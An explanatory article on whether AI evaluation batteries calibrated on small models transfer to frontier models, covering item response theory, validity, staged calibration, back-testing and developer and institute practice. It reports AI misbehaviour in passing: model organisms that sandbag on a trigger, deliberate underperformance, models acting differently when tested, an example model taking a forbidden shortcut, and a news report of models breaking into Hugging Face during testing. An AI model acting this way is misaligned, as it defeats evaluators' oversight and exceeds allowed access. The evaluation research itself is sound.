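# Transferring AI evaluation batteries validated on small models to larger frontier models

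## Evaluation batteries, validity, and why testing starts on small models

An AI evaluation battery is a fixed set of questions, tasks or scenarios that developers and outside evaluators give to an AI model and score as a set, to find out what the model can do or how it tends to behave. Most current batteries are for large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text, answer in text and, increasingly, act through software tools. The people who build a battery usually try it first on models they already have, which tend to be small, cheap or old. They drop the questions that don't work, adjust the scoring and learn what high and low scores mean. Then they run the battery on a much larger model, often a frontier model (one of the most capable available), whose abilities nobody yet knows, and interpret its score the same way. Whether that interpretation is justified is a measurement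 problem, and people who design tests for humans have worked on their own version of it for about a century.

The models in the first round are called the *calibration models* ("source models" in some papers) because the builders use these models' responses to select, check and tune the battery. The larger or newer model is the *target model*.

Each entry in a battery is an *item*: one question, task or scenario, together with the rule for scoring it. GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, is a simple example. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks (test sets on which researchers compare models), breaks GSM8K into three parts: the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to write a short answer to a word problem, and the metric is an exact match with the stored answer. The scoring rule deserves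 as much attention as the question. *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 8.8% of GSM8K's items contain errors, including one where the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". Removing those items moved one of the eleven models compared from ninth place to second.

A *capability evaluation* measures what a model can do, and a *behaviour evaluation* measures what it tends to do when it has several options, also called its propensities. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides 8,376 items for 28 propensities, from risk aversion to ultracrepidarianism, the habit of answering as an expert without the necessary knowledge. Each item offers three options: one that serves the stated objective, one that expresses the bias under study, and one that is wrong for an unrelated reason. More ability never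 hurts on a maths test, but a model can be too cautious or too reckless for a task. Each item therefore has a range, on a scale from −3 to +3, and a model whose propensity falls within that range should choose the right option.

The two kinds of evaluation get mixed up in practice. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) points out that a model may fail a task because a propensity distorts its decision rather than because it lacks the skill. For example, a model that reads well but always gives an answer will do badly on a reading test if the passage doesn't answer half the questions.

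### What validation can show

Mathematical reasoning and risk aversion are *constructs*, theoretical quantities that *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts with directly measurable ones such as a person's height. Validating a battery means collecting evidence that its scores reflect the construct. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* that machine-learning researchers tend to go straight from a loose concept to a test, with little work on what the concept covers. The review by Bean and colleagues partly supports this. Of the benchmark papers they read, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

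Evidence about *content* concerns whether the items cover the construct. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues note that a model's results on those problems would not predict its performance with larger numbers, which language models struggle with.

*Reliability* is how consistent a model's scores stay when the prompt is reworded, the grader changes or a fresh sample of items is used. The Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook on AI measurement reports that the effects of prompt wording and annotator disagreement are often larger than the differences between the models being compared. The textbook treats reliability as the easier half of the work because good tools for it exist. A battery with reliable scores can still measure the wrong construct.

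Another kind of validity evidence is *internal structure*, the pattern of which items models pass and fail together. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) gives an example from bAbI Task 15, which tests basic deduction with questions such as which animal Emily the wolf fears. The items fell into three clusters that followed the correct answer, rather than grouping together as they should if they all measured deduction. One cluster held only items whose answer was "sheep", and another held almost only items whose answer was "wolf". Part of the difference between models was a tendency to name particular animals, which a total score could not have revealed.

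Tests within a behaviour battery can even correlate negatively with each other. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks on up to 192 models. Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test whether models refuse harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. Both correlated negatively, between −0.67 and −0.77, with a test that rewards models for answering harmless requests that look harmful. Averaging all eight benchmarks into one safety score would therefore combine opposed tendencies.

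Finally, scores should agree with something outside the battery. Agreement with other tests of the same construct is called convergent evidence. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.99 between model abilities on the easy and challenging halves of ARC, a set of science questions, and 0.80 between the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME. Because two benchmarks may share the same defects, agreement with a real outcome (a *criterion*), such as how a model behaves with actual users, is stronger evidence, but it is much rarer. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues note that their shortened tests reproduce the scores of the full benchmarks, which does not show that the full benchmarks predict safety in deployment.

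### Valid for which models?

The usual reference for "validity" is *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a handbook that the American Educational Research Association publishes jointly with two other professional bodies. It defines validity as the support that evidence and theory give to a particular interpretation of scores for a particular use. Bandalos (2018), in *Measurement Theory and Applications for the Social Sciences*, adopts that definition but concedes that no definition satisfies everyone in the debate. Under any of them, though, it is hard to avoid the conclusion that "a valid test" is shorthand at best. The evidence supports a statement such as "among models of this sort, a higher score means better deductive reasoning", which covers only models of that sort.

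*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) illustrates this with questionnaires designed for humans. A language model can agree with the sentence "I worry about the future", but human anxiety presupposes a persistent self and a body that threats can harm, and nobody has established that a language model has either. The same score could therefore mean something different for a model than for a person. Moving from a small language model to a large one is a much smaller change than moving from a person to a machine, but experiments are needed to find out how much smaller.

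*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) holds that giving every model the same test in the same way is neither necessary nor sufficient for valid measurement. Suppose an evaluator caps every answer at 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A model that gives short answers never reaches the cap, but one that reasons at length may be cut off before it answers, and its low score then reflects the cap. The evaluator needs measurement invariance, which means that models equal on the construct (the property the test is meant to measure) have the same distribution of scores whatever group they belong to.

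Even an item's difficulty depends on which models took the test. The item-level study that found the bAbI clusters also covered MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, using 66 models from before November 2023, and MMLU-Pro, a successor meant to be harder, using 72 models from after June 2024. Many MMLU-Pro items were very easy for the later models. Because the study measured an item's difficulty as the sampled models' average score on it, its figures for the two exams are not comparable. In a further check with 122 models, resampling the pool or leaving out one developer at a time changed the MMLU-Pro item statistics rather little. This is reassuring, but the check did not add a model stronger than all the rest, which is the case a frontier evaluator faces.

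### Reasons for starting small

The first reason to start on small models is that they are cheaper and faster to test. The safety benchmarks of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues contain 5,255 items, so a full run on 192 models produces about a million responses. A builder who has to repeat such a run after each revision will want cheap models for it. *Signal and Noise* (2025) describes small-scale experiments as ubiquitous in language-model development too, for instance to choose a mixture of training data before paying for the large run. It also warns that the results are not always reliable, since on some benchmarks models score no better than chance until training reaches a large scale. Battery builders face a similar problem, because if every calibration model fails an item, builders cannot tell from the responses whether the item works.

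A second advantage of small models is that there are more of them. Item statistics need many respondents, and while studies of human test-takers often have thousands, studies of language models have few. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) had 24. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues show how unreliable item statistics can be when there are few models. They split their models into two halves, picked the 25 items that best separated strong from weak models in one half, and tested the same items on the other. On HarmBench, those items kept only 38% of their apparent separating power. Using statistical methods to limit extreme estimates raised the figure to 76%. Only a handful of models are at the frontier at any one time, so a battery calibrated on those alone would rest on far less evidence.

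Many smaller models also have open weights, so anyone can download the numbers that make up the model. An evaluator can then keep the exact version, rerun it later and retrain it. Evaluators have no guarantee of being able to do this with a model they can reach only through a company's interface. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues list several ways a provider's unannounced changes can alter a model's behaviour while its name stays the same.

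For tests on dangerous subjects, starting with a weak model is safer. A new test's safeguards are most likely to have gaps the first time it is run, and a weak model is less able to exploit them than a strong one.

The last reason, which applies mainly to behaviour evaluations, is that the builder can plant a behaviour in a model and see whether the test finds it. Researchers call such a model a model organism. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues made simple ones by telling models in a prompt that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, either on every item or only on certain ones. Their statistical check, set to raise a false alarm on 10% of ordinary models, caught 90% of the runs where the caution applied only to the model's weakest category of harm and 97% of those where a trigger phrase switched it on. It caught only 35% of the runs where the caution applied to every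 item. The researchers could count these misses because they knew in advance which models had been given the prompt. They acknowledge that a behaviour produced by a one-paragraph prompt may be easier to catch than one that arises in training.

### The two-parameter model

Much of the work on shortening and transferring batteries uses *item response theory* (IRT), a family of statistical models from educational testing. The commonest version in this literature has two parameters for each item:

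P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P is the probability that a given model passes a given item. The model's *ability*, θ (theta), is its position on a scale that no one observes directly. The item's *difficulty*, b, is its position on the same scale, and its *discrimination*, a, sets how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes b. The function exp is the exponential.

For an item with a = 1.5 and b = 0, a model at θ = 0 has an exponent of zero. Since exp(0) is 1, P is 1/2, and the model succeeds 50% of the time. At θ = 1, the exponent is −1.5, exp(−1.5) is about 0.223, and P is 1/1.223, or about 82%. At θ = 3, P is about 99%, which is the ceiling, since a still better model would have almost the same chance of success. With a weaker discrimination of 0.5, going from θ = 0 to θ = 1 would raise the chance of success only from 50% to 62%.

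Builders estimate a and b for every item, and θ for every calibration model, from a table of passes and failures. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) sets out the next move, which is transfer in its most basic form: hold the item values fixed and find the θ that makes a new model's answers most probable. Suppose three items have a = 1.5 and difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, and the new model passes the two easier ones and fails the hardest. The best-fitting ability is about 0.62. (Three items would leave a huge margin of error; real batteries use dozens or thousands.)

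The ability scale has no natural zero, so Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fix it by assuming that abilities follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A θ of 1 therefore means roughly one standard deviation above the average of the calibration models. On the harmful-request tests, they code a refusal as a correct answer, so high "ability" there means only that the model refuses a lot, not that it is a better model.

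The Rasch, or one-parameter, model gives all items the same discrimination. The three-parameter model, as *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) presents it, adds a floor c for lucky guesses: P = c + (1 − c)/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b))). With four options and c = 0.25, a model passes an item whose difficulty equals its ability 62.5% of the time. On their safety data, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues could reject the Rasch model for all eight benchmarks and found little gain from a guessing parameter. The one-, two- and three-parameter versions all assume that one number is enough to describe an AI model's ability. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) relaxes this assumption by placing models and items on a two-dimensional map, where a model does better on nearby items than its overall ability would imply.

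### Items, scale and decision rule

An evaluator who says that a battery "transfers" to a larger model may be making a claim about the items, the numerical scale or the decision based on the score. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

The *items* transfer if they still measure the same construct in the target model and the scoring rule still grades that model's answers correctly. A deduction problem doesn't transfer if its answer was in the target model's training data, or if the grader rejects a correct answer because of its form.

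The *scale* transfers if the values of a and b from the calibration models also hold for the target. They may not hold, even if every item remains a sensible question. In the three-item example, suppose that each item is one unit easier for the new kind of model than for the old, perhaps because its training included much practice in that format. Its true ability is then about −0.38, not 0.62. The error can't be detected from its three answers, because an ability of −0.38 with the easier items fits them as well as 0.62 with the original difficulties.

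A *decision rule* attaches an action to a score. For example, a developer might add safeguards before release to any model above θ = 1. The developer may have chosen that threshold because calibration models above it could help a novice through a dangerous procedure in a separate trial. The rule transfers only if the relationship between score and danger also holds for the target model. That relationship can change even if the scale remains valid, for example when the new model has better tools. In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek argues that the word "validity" has confused two separate tasks, supporting what a score means and supporting what people do with it. His proposal is contested, but the separation is useful for frontier testing. Some decision rules also need no scale, such as "any model that completes this intrusion unaided gets the strictest controls",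 which requires only an item that works.

### Different ways of being larger

"Larger" can refer to a model's number of parameters (the adjustable values inside it), the computation used to train it, its capability or, loosely, its release date. These usually rise together, but exceptions are common enough to matter. The Stanford AIMS Lab, drawing on *Item Response Scaling Laws*, reports that a model's estimated ability, θ, increases linearly with the logarithm of training computation. In the *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (2025), scores rose with parameter count overall, but a small Llama 3.1 model with extra training on Estonian data scored well above the trend, and the far larger GPT-OSS-120B scored below it. Parameter count is also ambiguous, since some models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one word.

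Whether a battery's items are too easy for a target model depends on how capable the target is relative to the calibration models. Release date and training method also matter, because even a new model of ordinary ability may have been trained on the items or may reach its answers in an unfamiliar way. If an evaluator reports only the calibration models' parameter counts, readers can't judge either problem.

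## The stages from pilot models to the frontier model, and what each stage assumes

Many models fall between a small open-weight model and a new frontier model in strength. An evaluator who tests them from weakest to strongest can find a faulty item or a wrong assumption while it is still easy to fix. Organisations do this differently, and the seven stages below are an idealised sequence rather than any one developer's procedure.

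This section illustrates the stages with an invented battery of 200 computer security items. In the 150 capability items, the model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string, which a program checks against the stored answer. The other 50 items measure behaviour. Their instructions restrict the model to certain machines, but the quickest route to its goal uses a machine that is off limits, and the grader records whether the model uses that machine. The builder scores the two parts separately.

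In the table, *elicitation* means the prompts, tools, token budget and extra tuning that an evaluator uses to bring out what a model can do. A *checkpoint* is a copy of a model saved partway through training.

| Stage | What goes in | Frozen | Open to revision | What stops the programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Draft | Definition of the construct; domain experts | The definition | Everything else | Experts disagree about what a pass would show |
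| 2. Pilot | 30 small open-weight models | The definition | Wording, graders, individual items | Scores depend mainly on format |
| 3. Ladder of sizes | Five sizes of one model family | Wording, graders, and the rule for how much elicitation each model gets | Which items stay in | Scores follow size in no regular way |
| 4. Other families | 12 models from four other developers | The 200 items | Item difficulty and discrimination; thresholds | Equally able models from different families differ on many items |
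| 5. Previous frontier model | One model, with written predictions | Items, item values, thresholds | The margin of error on forecasts | The predictions fail, or the model passes nearly everything |
| 6. Checkpoints | Copies of the new model during training | As in stage 5 | Testing schedule and security | A score crosses a threshold |
| 7. Final model | The version for release, with its tools | Everything | Nothing until the results are out | Evidence that a premise has failed |

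### From draft items to a ladder of sizes

Drafting begins with an account of how the capability could lead to harm, which evaluators call a risk model or threat model. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from what is now the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that without a risk model, nobody can translate a test result into a judgement about risk. AISI also found that a model's performance can vary greatly from one area of cyber security to another, so the 150 capability items have to cover several areas. In the example, a security specialist solves each item by hand. The builder then starts the pilot, assuming that passing an item requires the skill named in the definition.

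In the pilot, all 30 small models fail 64 of the capability items. Those failures don't show that the items work, so the builder runs the specialist's solutions through the grader. The grader rejects 11 of them over formatting details, and the builder fixes it. The behaviour items are harder to check because small models seldom find the forbidden shortcut, and so seldom take it. When a model doesn't take the shortcut, the builder can't tell whether it obeyed the rule or was unable to find a way around it.

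One remedy is to make a model organism by training a pilot model to take the shortcut. But such fine-tuning (a short round of extra training) only approximates how the habit would arise in a real model. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) discusses a similar problem in studies of how much private text a model leaks. Researchers often fine-tune the model on that text many times, whereas main training typically includes a text only once, so the fine-tuning tends to exaggerate the leak.

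Moving beyond the pilot assumes that items which work on small models measure the same thing in larger ones. The ladder consists of five sizes of one model family, built by one developer with the same data and methods. From smallest to largest, they pass 15, 33, 57, 84 and 105 of the 150 capability items. Since little besides size differs between them, the builder can attribute the rise to size, which would be much harder with models from different companies. The larger models also pass 28 of the items that every pilot model failed, so the builder now has some data on those items. Moving to other families then assumes that the relation between size and score isn't peculiar to this family.

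### From other families to the final model

Adding twelve models from four other developers tests that assumption and brings the total to 47, enough for a rough estimate of each item's difficulty and discrimination. However, König and colleagues point out that averaging over families makes an estimate more precise but can make it wrong for any particular family. Families also differ in age, and there is evidence that developers increasingly tune training data to resemble benchmark tasks, so a newer model's high score may come from practice with the format. Some companies also test many variants privately and publish only the best result, which makes the models outsiders see look better than they are.

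The builder now also sets the score at which extra safeguards apply. In the example, it is 135 of the 150 capability items, more than any of the 47 models has passed. No data yet link that score to danger, though experts may have good reasons for choosing it.

Moving to the previous frontier model assumes a common scale, meaning that the item values hold for it too. The builder writes down a prediction of 117 to 131 passes, and the model gets 129. The prediction has succeeded, but only 21 items remain for the new model to gain, so its score can rise by at most 14 percentage points, however large the real advance. Keeping the same 200 items assumes that the new model's ability won't exceed what they can measure. Writing harder items is safer, but it requires keeping old and new scores on one scale.

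Testing a model only after training ends would leave some dangers unexamined. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from an industry body of frontier developers, notes that a model capable of acting on its own may take unexpected actions even in a controlled setting, and that someone could steal its weights during training. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, a July 2026 news article, reports that OpenAI's models broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face during safety testing. In the same article, Marius Hobbhahn, head of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argues that a misaligned model would do harm during training or internal tests, so public release is no longer the barrier that matters.

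In the example, the last checkpoint passes 131 items, just under the threshold, and the developer assumes that the finished model will be much the same. The finished model passes 141 and takes the forbidden shortcut in 9 of the 50 behaviour items.

Someone may well discover a broken item only at this point. The Frontier Model Forum observes that design flaws often first come to light during the evaluation. An evaluator who finds one can publish the score under the frozen rules next to a corrected score, so readers can see how much the correction mattered. The Forum's conclusion that preregistration (fixing the method in writing beforehand) may sometimes be undesirable therefore seems too hasty.

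### The premises

The evaluator now wants to conclude that the new model is more capable than all the earlier ones, and that it needs the extra safeguards. Several premises stand between the count of 141 and that conclusion:

1. The items call on the same skill or tendency in the target model as in the calibration models (*same construct*).
2. The target model isn't so far above the calibration models that it passes nearly everything, or that their results have no bearing on it (*overlap in ability*).
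3. The item difficulties and discriminations estimated on the calibration models hold for the target (*common scale*).
4. The pattern that links scores to size continues beyond the largest model tested (*stable relation with size*).
5. Every model had enough help to show what it could do (*comparable elicitation*).
6. The model acts as it would outside a test, which it may not do if it can tell the difference (*no effect of the test on conduct*).

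Few conclusions need all six. A forecast made before the new model exists depends on the relation with model size, but once the evaluator can test the model, its actual score replaces the forecast. If the model succeeds unaided on the hardest practice system, the evaluator can interpret that result without a scale. Reassuring conclusions need far more support, because to infer from a low score that a model *cannot* do something, the evaluator has to rule out poor prompting, a badly chosen task and a model that is deliberately underperforming.

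Testing models under the same conditions can conflict with measuring the most they can do. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports results under a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task, which AISI keeps so that it can compare new models with old ones. AISI acknowledges that the cap understates what models can do, and recent models gain disproportionately from bigger budgets. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time under the cap, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap. A fixed cap is useful for tracking a trend, but a failure under it is weak evidence that a model lacks the skill.

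Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, want regulators to make developers publish premises of this kind, each with a justification for outside experts to review. For an existing model, these include the premises that evaluators have considered every relevant route to harm, that the test tasks are good proxies for the dangerous ones, and that elicitation was adequate. They require that a model that fails the proxy be unable to do the dangerous task. In the example, a model that failed most of the 150 items but could obtain passwords by deceiving employees would violate that condition.

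Extending evaluation results to future models requires more assumptions. The safety plans that Barnett and Thiergart describe rely on tests for *precursor* capabilities, which should appear before the dangerous ones. This works only if the precursors are necessary for the dangerous capabilities, if evaluators track everything that drives capability, and if the gap in training computation between the precursor and the dangerous capability is large enough for a test to fall within it. Barnett and Thiergart think nobody can robustly justify the third assumption, because there is no method for predicting how large the gap is or whether it exists.

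They would halt development wherever the justifications fall short. They also say that many of the assumptions cannot currently be well justified, so this rule might halt most frontier development. Someone who finds that unacceptable can still accept the duty to declare assumptions, which gives a reviewer something specific to check.

### What experiments on small models can establish

König and colleagues explain why the relation with size is so hard to secure. Their subject is research on how to train models, in which a researcher tries a change on a cheap *proxy model* and hopes that it will have the same effect on an expensive one. They write the effect of a change as

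τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

The training recipe, ψ (psi), covers everything the developer controls, such as the architecture, the data and the random seeds. Here *a* is the change to the recipe, ∅ is no change, *y* is the outcome, and E is the average over random variation. If adding mathematics texts to a recipe raises the average benchmark score from 40% to 46%, τ (tau) is 6 percentage points for that recipe.

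They adopt four kinds of validity from the social sciences. *Statistical validity* concerns whether the estimate is reliable given the sample size. *Internal validity* concerns whether the change caused the difference, and *construct validity* whether the researcher changed and measured what the question was about. *External validity* concerns whether the result carries over to the recipe of interest. If ψ′ is a scaled-down version of ψ, external validity requires τ to be the same for both or, in a weaker version, to vary predictably with scale.

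Proxy models do well on statistical and internal validity because researchers can train many of them and control what differs. They usually preserve construct validity too, since the change and the outcome stay the same. König and colleagues set aside whether the benchmark was a good measure in the first place, but a battery builder can't ignore that question. The main threat is to external validity. König and colleagues argue that experiments on proxies alone can't determine whether a result will carry over to a larger scale or a different recipe, so someone has to run an experiment at the larger scale.

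The ladder in the example shows why. A smooth curve through 15, 33, 57, 84 and 105 passes might predict about 122 at the next size. But a curve that levels off at 110 also fits the five points, and so does one that jumps to 145. Testing more models of the same five sizes would make each point more precise but wouldn't rule out any of these curves.

Attempts to predict a large model's performance from smaller proxies have had mixed results. One developer accurately predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion parameters from proxies that used a thousandth of the computation. However, several studies report that the scaling laws behind such predictions hold only while the mixture of training data stays the same. A behaviour that appears only above a certain model size will also be absent from any proxy below that size. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt found that methods that estimate a full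 benchmark score from a few items fail for the strongest models.

A battery builder usually trains no models, so the argument doesn't apply exactly. But the builder makes the same kind of inference when they establish something about the items on models of one scale and assert that it holds for a model of another.

### Back-testing

König and colleagues address doubts about a shortcut by running the full experiment and checking whether the results agree. That isn't possible for a model that doesn't exist yet, but a builder can treat the strongest models now available as unknown, build everything on the weaker ones, and then check the results on the strongest. This is called *back-testing*, as in finance.

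The example has 48 models, including the previous frontier model. The builder ranks them by some measure other than the battery, hides the top eight, and uses the remaining 40 to redo every step: choosing the items, estimating their difficulties, and setting the threshold. The builder then uses each hidden model's training computation to predict a range that should contain its score 80% of the time. If the method works, six or seven of the eight scores should fall inside their ranges.

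Suppose only three of the eight do, and the other five all score higher than predicted. If the misses were independent, three or fewer hits would happen about 1% of the time. Related models tend to miss together, so the evidence is weaker than that, but the builder would still have good reason to think the method underestimates strong models. The same exercise can show whether the hardest items still separate good models from better ones, and whether the graders still accept correct answers.

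A back-test that hides the eight strong models has to repeat the item selection without them, not only the statistics. If their results were used to select the items, they have already shaped the battery, and hiding them afterwards gives only weak evidence that it works on stronger models. Hiding eight models at random doesn't test this either, because some of the remaining models would be stronger than the hidden ones. A battery that has passed a back-test across a twofold increase in training compute is still untested across a tenfold increase.

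AISI's forecasts had an unplanned back-test of this kind. AISI tracks the length of cyber task, in human working time, that the best models complete 80% of the time. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The estimate looked stable, since leaving out any single model moved it only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The next two models AISI reported on, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, then exceeded the trend substantially, which checks within the existing models had not indicated. The size of the excess is uncertain because both models had near-perfect results on the longest tasks in the suite.

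Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluators could earn confidence by forecasting accurately over several generations of models, but that there may not be many generations left before models become dangerous. Back-testing on old models can provide some of that track record early, though the old models may differ from the next one in more than capability.

### What developers and institutes do

Training compute has helped to decide which models get tested. In its first year, AISI concentrated on systems likely to match or surpass the best existing ones, and it lists training compute, interpreted through scaling laws, as one way to identify them. It acknowledged that this approach could miss other risky systems. The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar screen among developers, in which models trained with fewer than a set number of arithmetic operations skip the assessments for dangerous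 capabilities unless they are specialised, for instance in biological sequences.

Such triggers are easy to apply, but they miss improvements from better tools or prompting. AISI therefore suggested retesting when a model passes the previous best during training, when it gains a tool such as web search, or when outsiders find better ways to draw out its abilities.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have all published safety frameworks, which specify in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risk without safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum describes how developers check for these capabilities. A *relative capability assessment* compares the new model with earlier ones, mostly on automated benchmarks, and takes days. The developer can stop testing there if the new model consistently scores below one that the developer has already judged safe, or if it is only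 modestly better than earlier models and appears far from any threshold of concern. The Forum warns that extrapolating from benchmarks becomes less reliable closer to a threshold.

If the comparison doesn't settle the question, the developer may run a *bottleneck assessment*, which tests whether the model supplies something that attackers would otherwise lack. This can take from a few days to a couple of weeks, and often compares the model with human experts. The system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the report Anthropic published with that model, compares the model's answers to questions about biological weapons with those of people with different levels of expertise. The most expensive option is a *threat simulation*, in which people or models attempt a large part of an attack in a safe form.

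For bottleneck assessments, some developers keep versions of a model that seldom refuse, so that refusals don't hide an ability. The Forum also recommends leaving a margin for techniques that users will discover after release, or treating results as valid only for a limited time. An unexpectedly low score also deserves attention, because it may result from a faulty setup or deliberate underperformance.

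AISI has described a similar escalation in three tiers, starting with automated tests. If these suggest a relevant jump in ability, evaluators spend one or two weeks on manual elicitation and some expert testing. A significant jump or a worrying result at this second tier can lead to several more weeks of work, including trials with human participants. AISI also uses separate tasks for improving its prompts and for scoring the model, since using the same tasks for both would inflate the result.

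Any escalation is most vulnerable to a false negative at the lowest tier, because then nobody runs the better test. AISI calls it a key open question how far results at one tier can stand in for those at a higher one. An evaluator could estimate the error rate by sending a few models to the higher tier regardless of their lower-tier results, but time is short. Some testers told Axios that they now get days rather than weeks with a model before release, and researchers often have to share one access point with a usage limit. A builder in that position needs to finish the work on earlier models, including the back-test, before the new one arrives.

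### Two checkpoints of one model

Testing during training relieves the time pressure only if a checkpoint is a good guide to the finished model. AISI's results for Claude Mythos Preview suggest caution. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) used a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take humans 20 hours. With a budget of 100 million tokens, the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview did not complete a second simulation, called Cooling Tower.

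AISI then received a newer checkpoint. In May it reported that this checkpoint completed the same 32-step attack simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. AISI commented that notable jumps in capability "do not always require new model releases".

If the two checkpoints were equally able and completed nine attacks between them in 20 attempts, a split at least as uneven as 3 and 6 would occur about 37% of the time. The comparison on that one simulation is therefore weak evidence of improvement, and the success on Cooling Tower adds to it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which combined results from about fifteen cyber benchmarks, also supports an improvement. It found the early checkpoint very close to GPT-5.5, and the later one well ahead of GPT-5.5 and about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with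 a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months.

According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's partners received the stronger version on 7 April, so AISI's first published result described a weaker model than the one already in use. Both versions were called "Mythos Preview", and some people who saw little difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had been looking at scores for the early checkpoint.

Developers have good reason to act at once if a checkpoint crosses a threshold, but a checkpoint that stays below it, like the one with 131 passes in the example, doesn't show that the finished model will too. Some developers are exploring automated ways to check that later changes keep a model acceptably close to the version they tested, but the Frontier Model Forum says these techniques are not yet reliable. The problem is worse for behaviour items because developers often use the last part of training to change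 how a model behaves.

### A trial too slow for every release

Justifying a threshold such as 135 passes requires evidence that models above it make a practical difference to an attacker. The most direct evidence comes from experiments in which people attempt the task with and without a model. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest such experiment in laboratory biology, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 had already outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, but nobody knew from such benchmark scores whether a beginner could use the model's answers to get results in the laboratory.

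Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to work with the internet, either alone or alongside current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The study ran 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Participants worked without human guidance on tasks that together modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether they completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

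Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed all three, against five of the 76 without (6.6%). On cell culture alone, the group with models did better (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They also got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps monitored. A statistical analysis done afterwards estimated that the success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times as high with models, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

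The result makes a very large benefit from the models unlikely but leaves a modest one possible. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. So few people in either group succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The trial used more than 20,000 hours of participants' time, and the available models changed while it was running. GPT-5 became available on 7 August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. Participants could also switch freely between models. The outcome therefore reflects a changing mixture of models and cannot be matched to one battery score. Even a result that matched one score would have provided only one data point, and a builder setting a threshold needs to know how the benefit grows as scores rise.

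By the time the paper appeared in February 2026, newer biology tools were available, and Hong and colleagues caution against using their figures to estimate the worst case at the frontier. The Frontier Model Forum suggests running such studies periodically, to assess risk across the field, rather than for each release. Running one for each release would probably cost too much. Between studies, a developer who relies on the trial has to assume that a given benchmark score still corresponds to as much help for a beginner as it did in mid-2025, even if interfaces and users' skills have changed.

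## Testing whether items measure the same thing in small and large models

Two of the premises behind the count of 141 were that the items call on the same skill in the target model as in the calibration models, and that their difficulties hold for it too. Both fail if a model's size affects its answers by some path other than its ability. Measurement invariance is the condition that rules this out, and its usual formal definition comes from the psychometrician William Meredith in 1993. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, give it as

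F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

X is the set of item scores, ξ (xi) is the construct, y is any particular level of it, g is the group a model belongs to, and F is the probability distribution of the scores. With small and large models as the groups, the equation holds if, among models of equal ability, knowing which are large doesn't help predict their scores. The equation can hold even if large models are more able on average.

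Sühr and colleagues doubt that test items measure the same thing across language models. The MMLU exam has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions, so a developer who fine-tunes a model on law can raise its total score without making it more generally intelligent. Two models with the same total may then differ in the ability the total is supposed to measure. This argument is strongest against broad claims about "general intelligence". It applies less to a battery that claims to measure only one skill, though the items in such a battery can still favour models trained in a particular way.

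### Degrees of invariance

Researchers usually test weaker versions of the condition in order of strictness, using a model of how each score depends on the construct:

X = α + λξ + ε

Here X is the score on one item or subtask. The *loading*, λ (lambda), is how much the score rises with each unit of the construct. The *intercept*, α (alpha), is the expected score when the construct is zero, and ε (epsilon) is noise.

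| Form of invariance | What must match across groups | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
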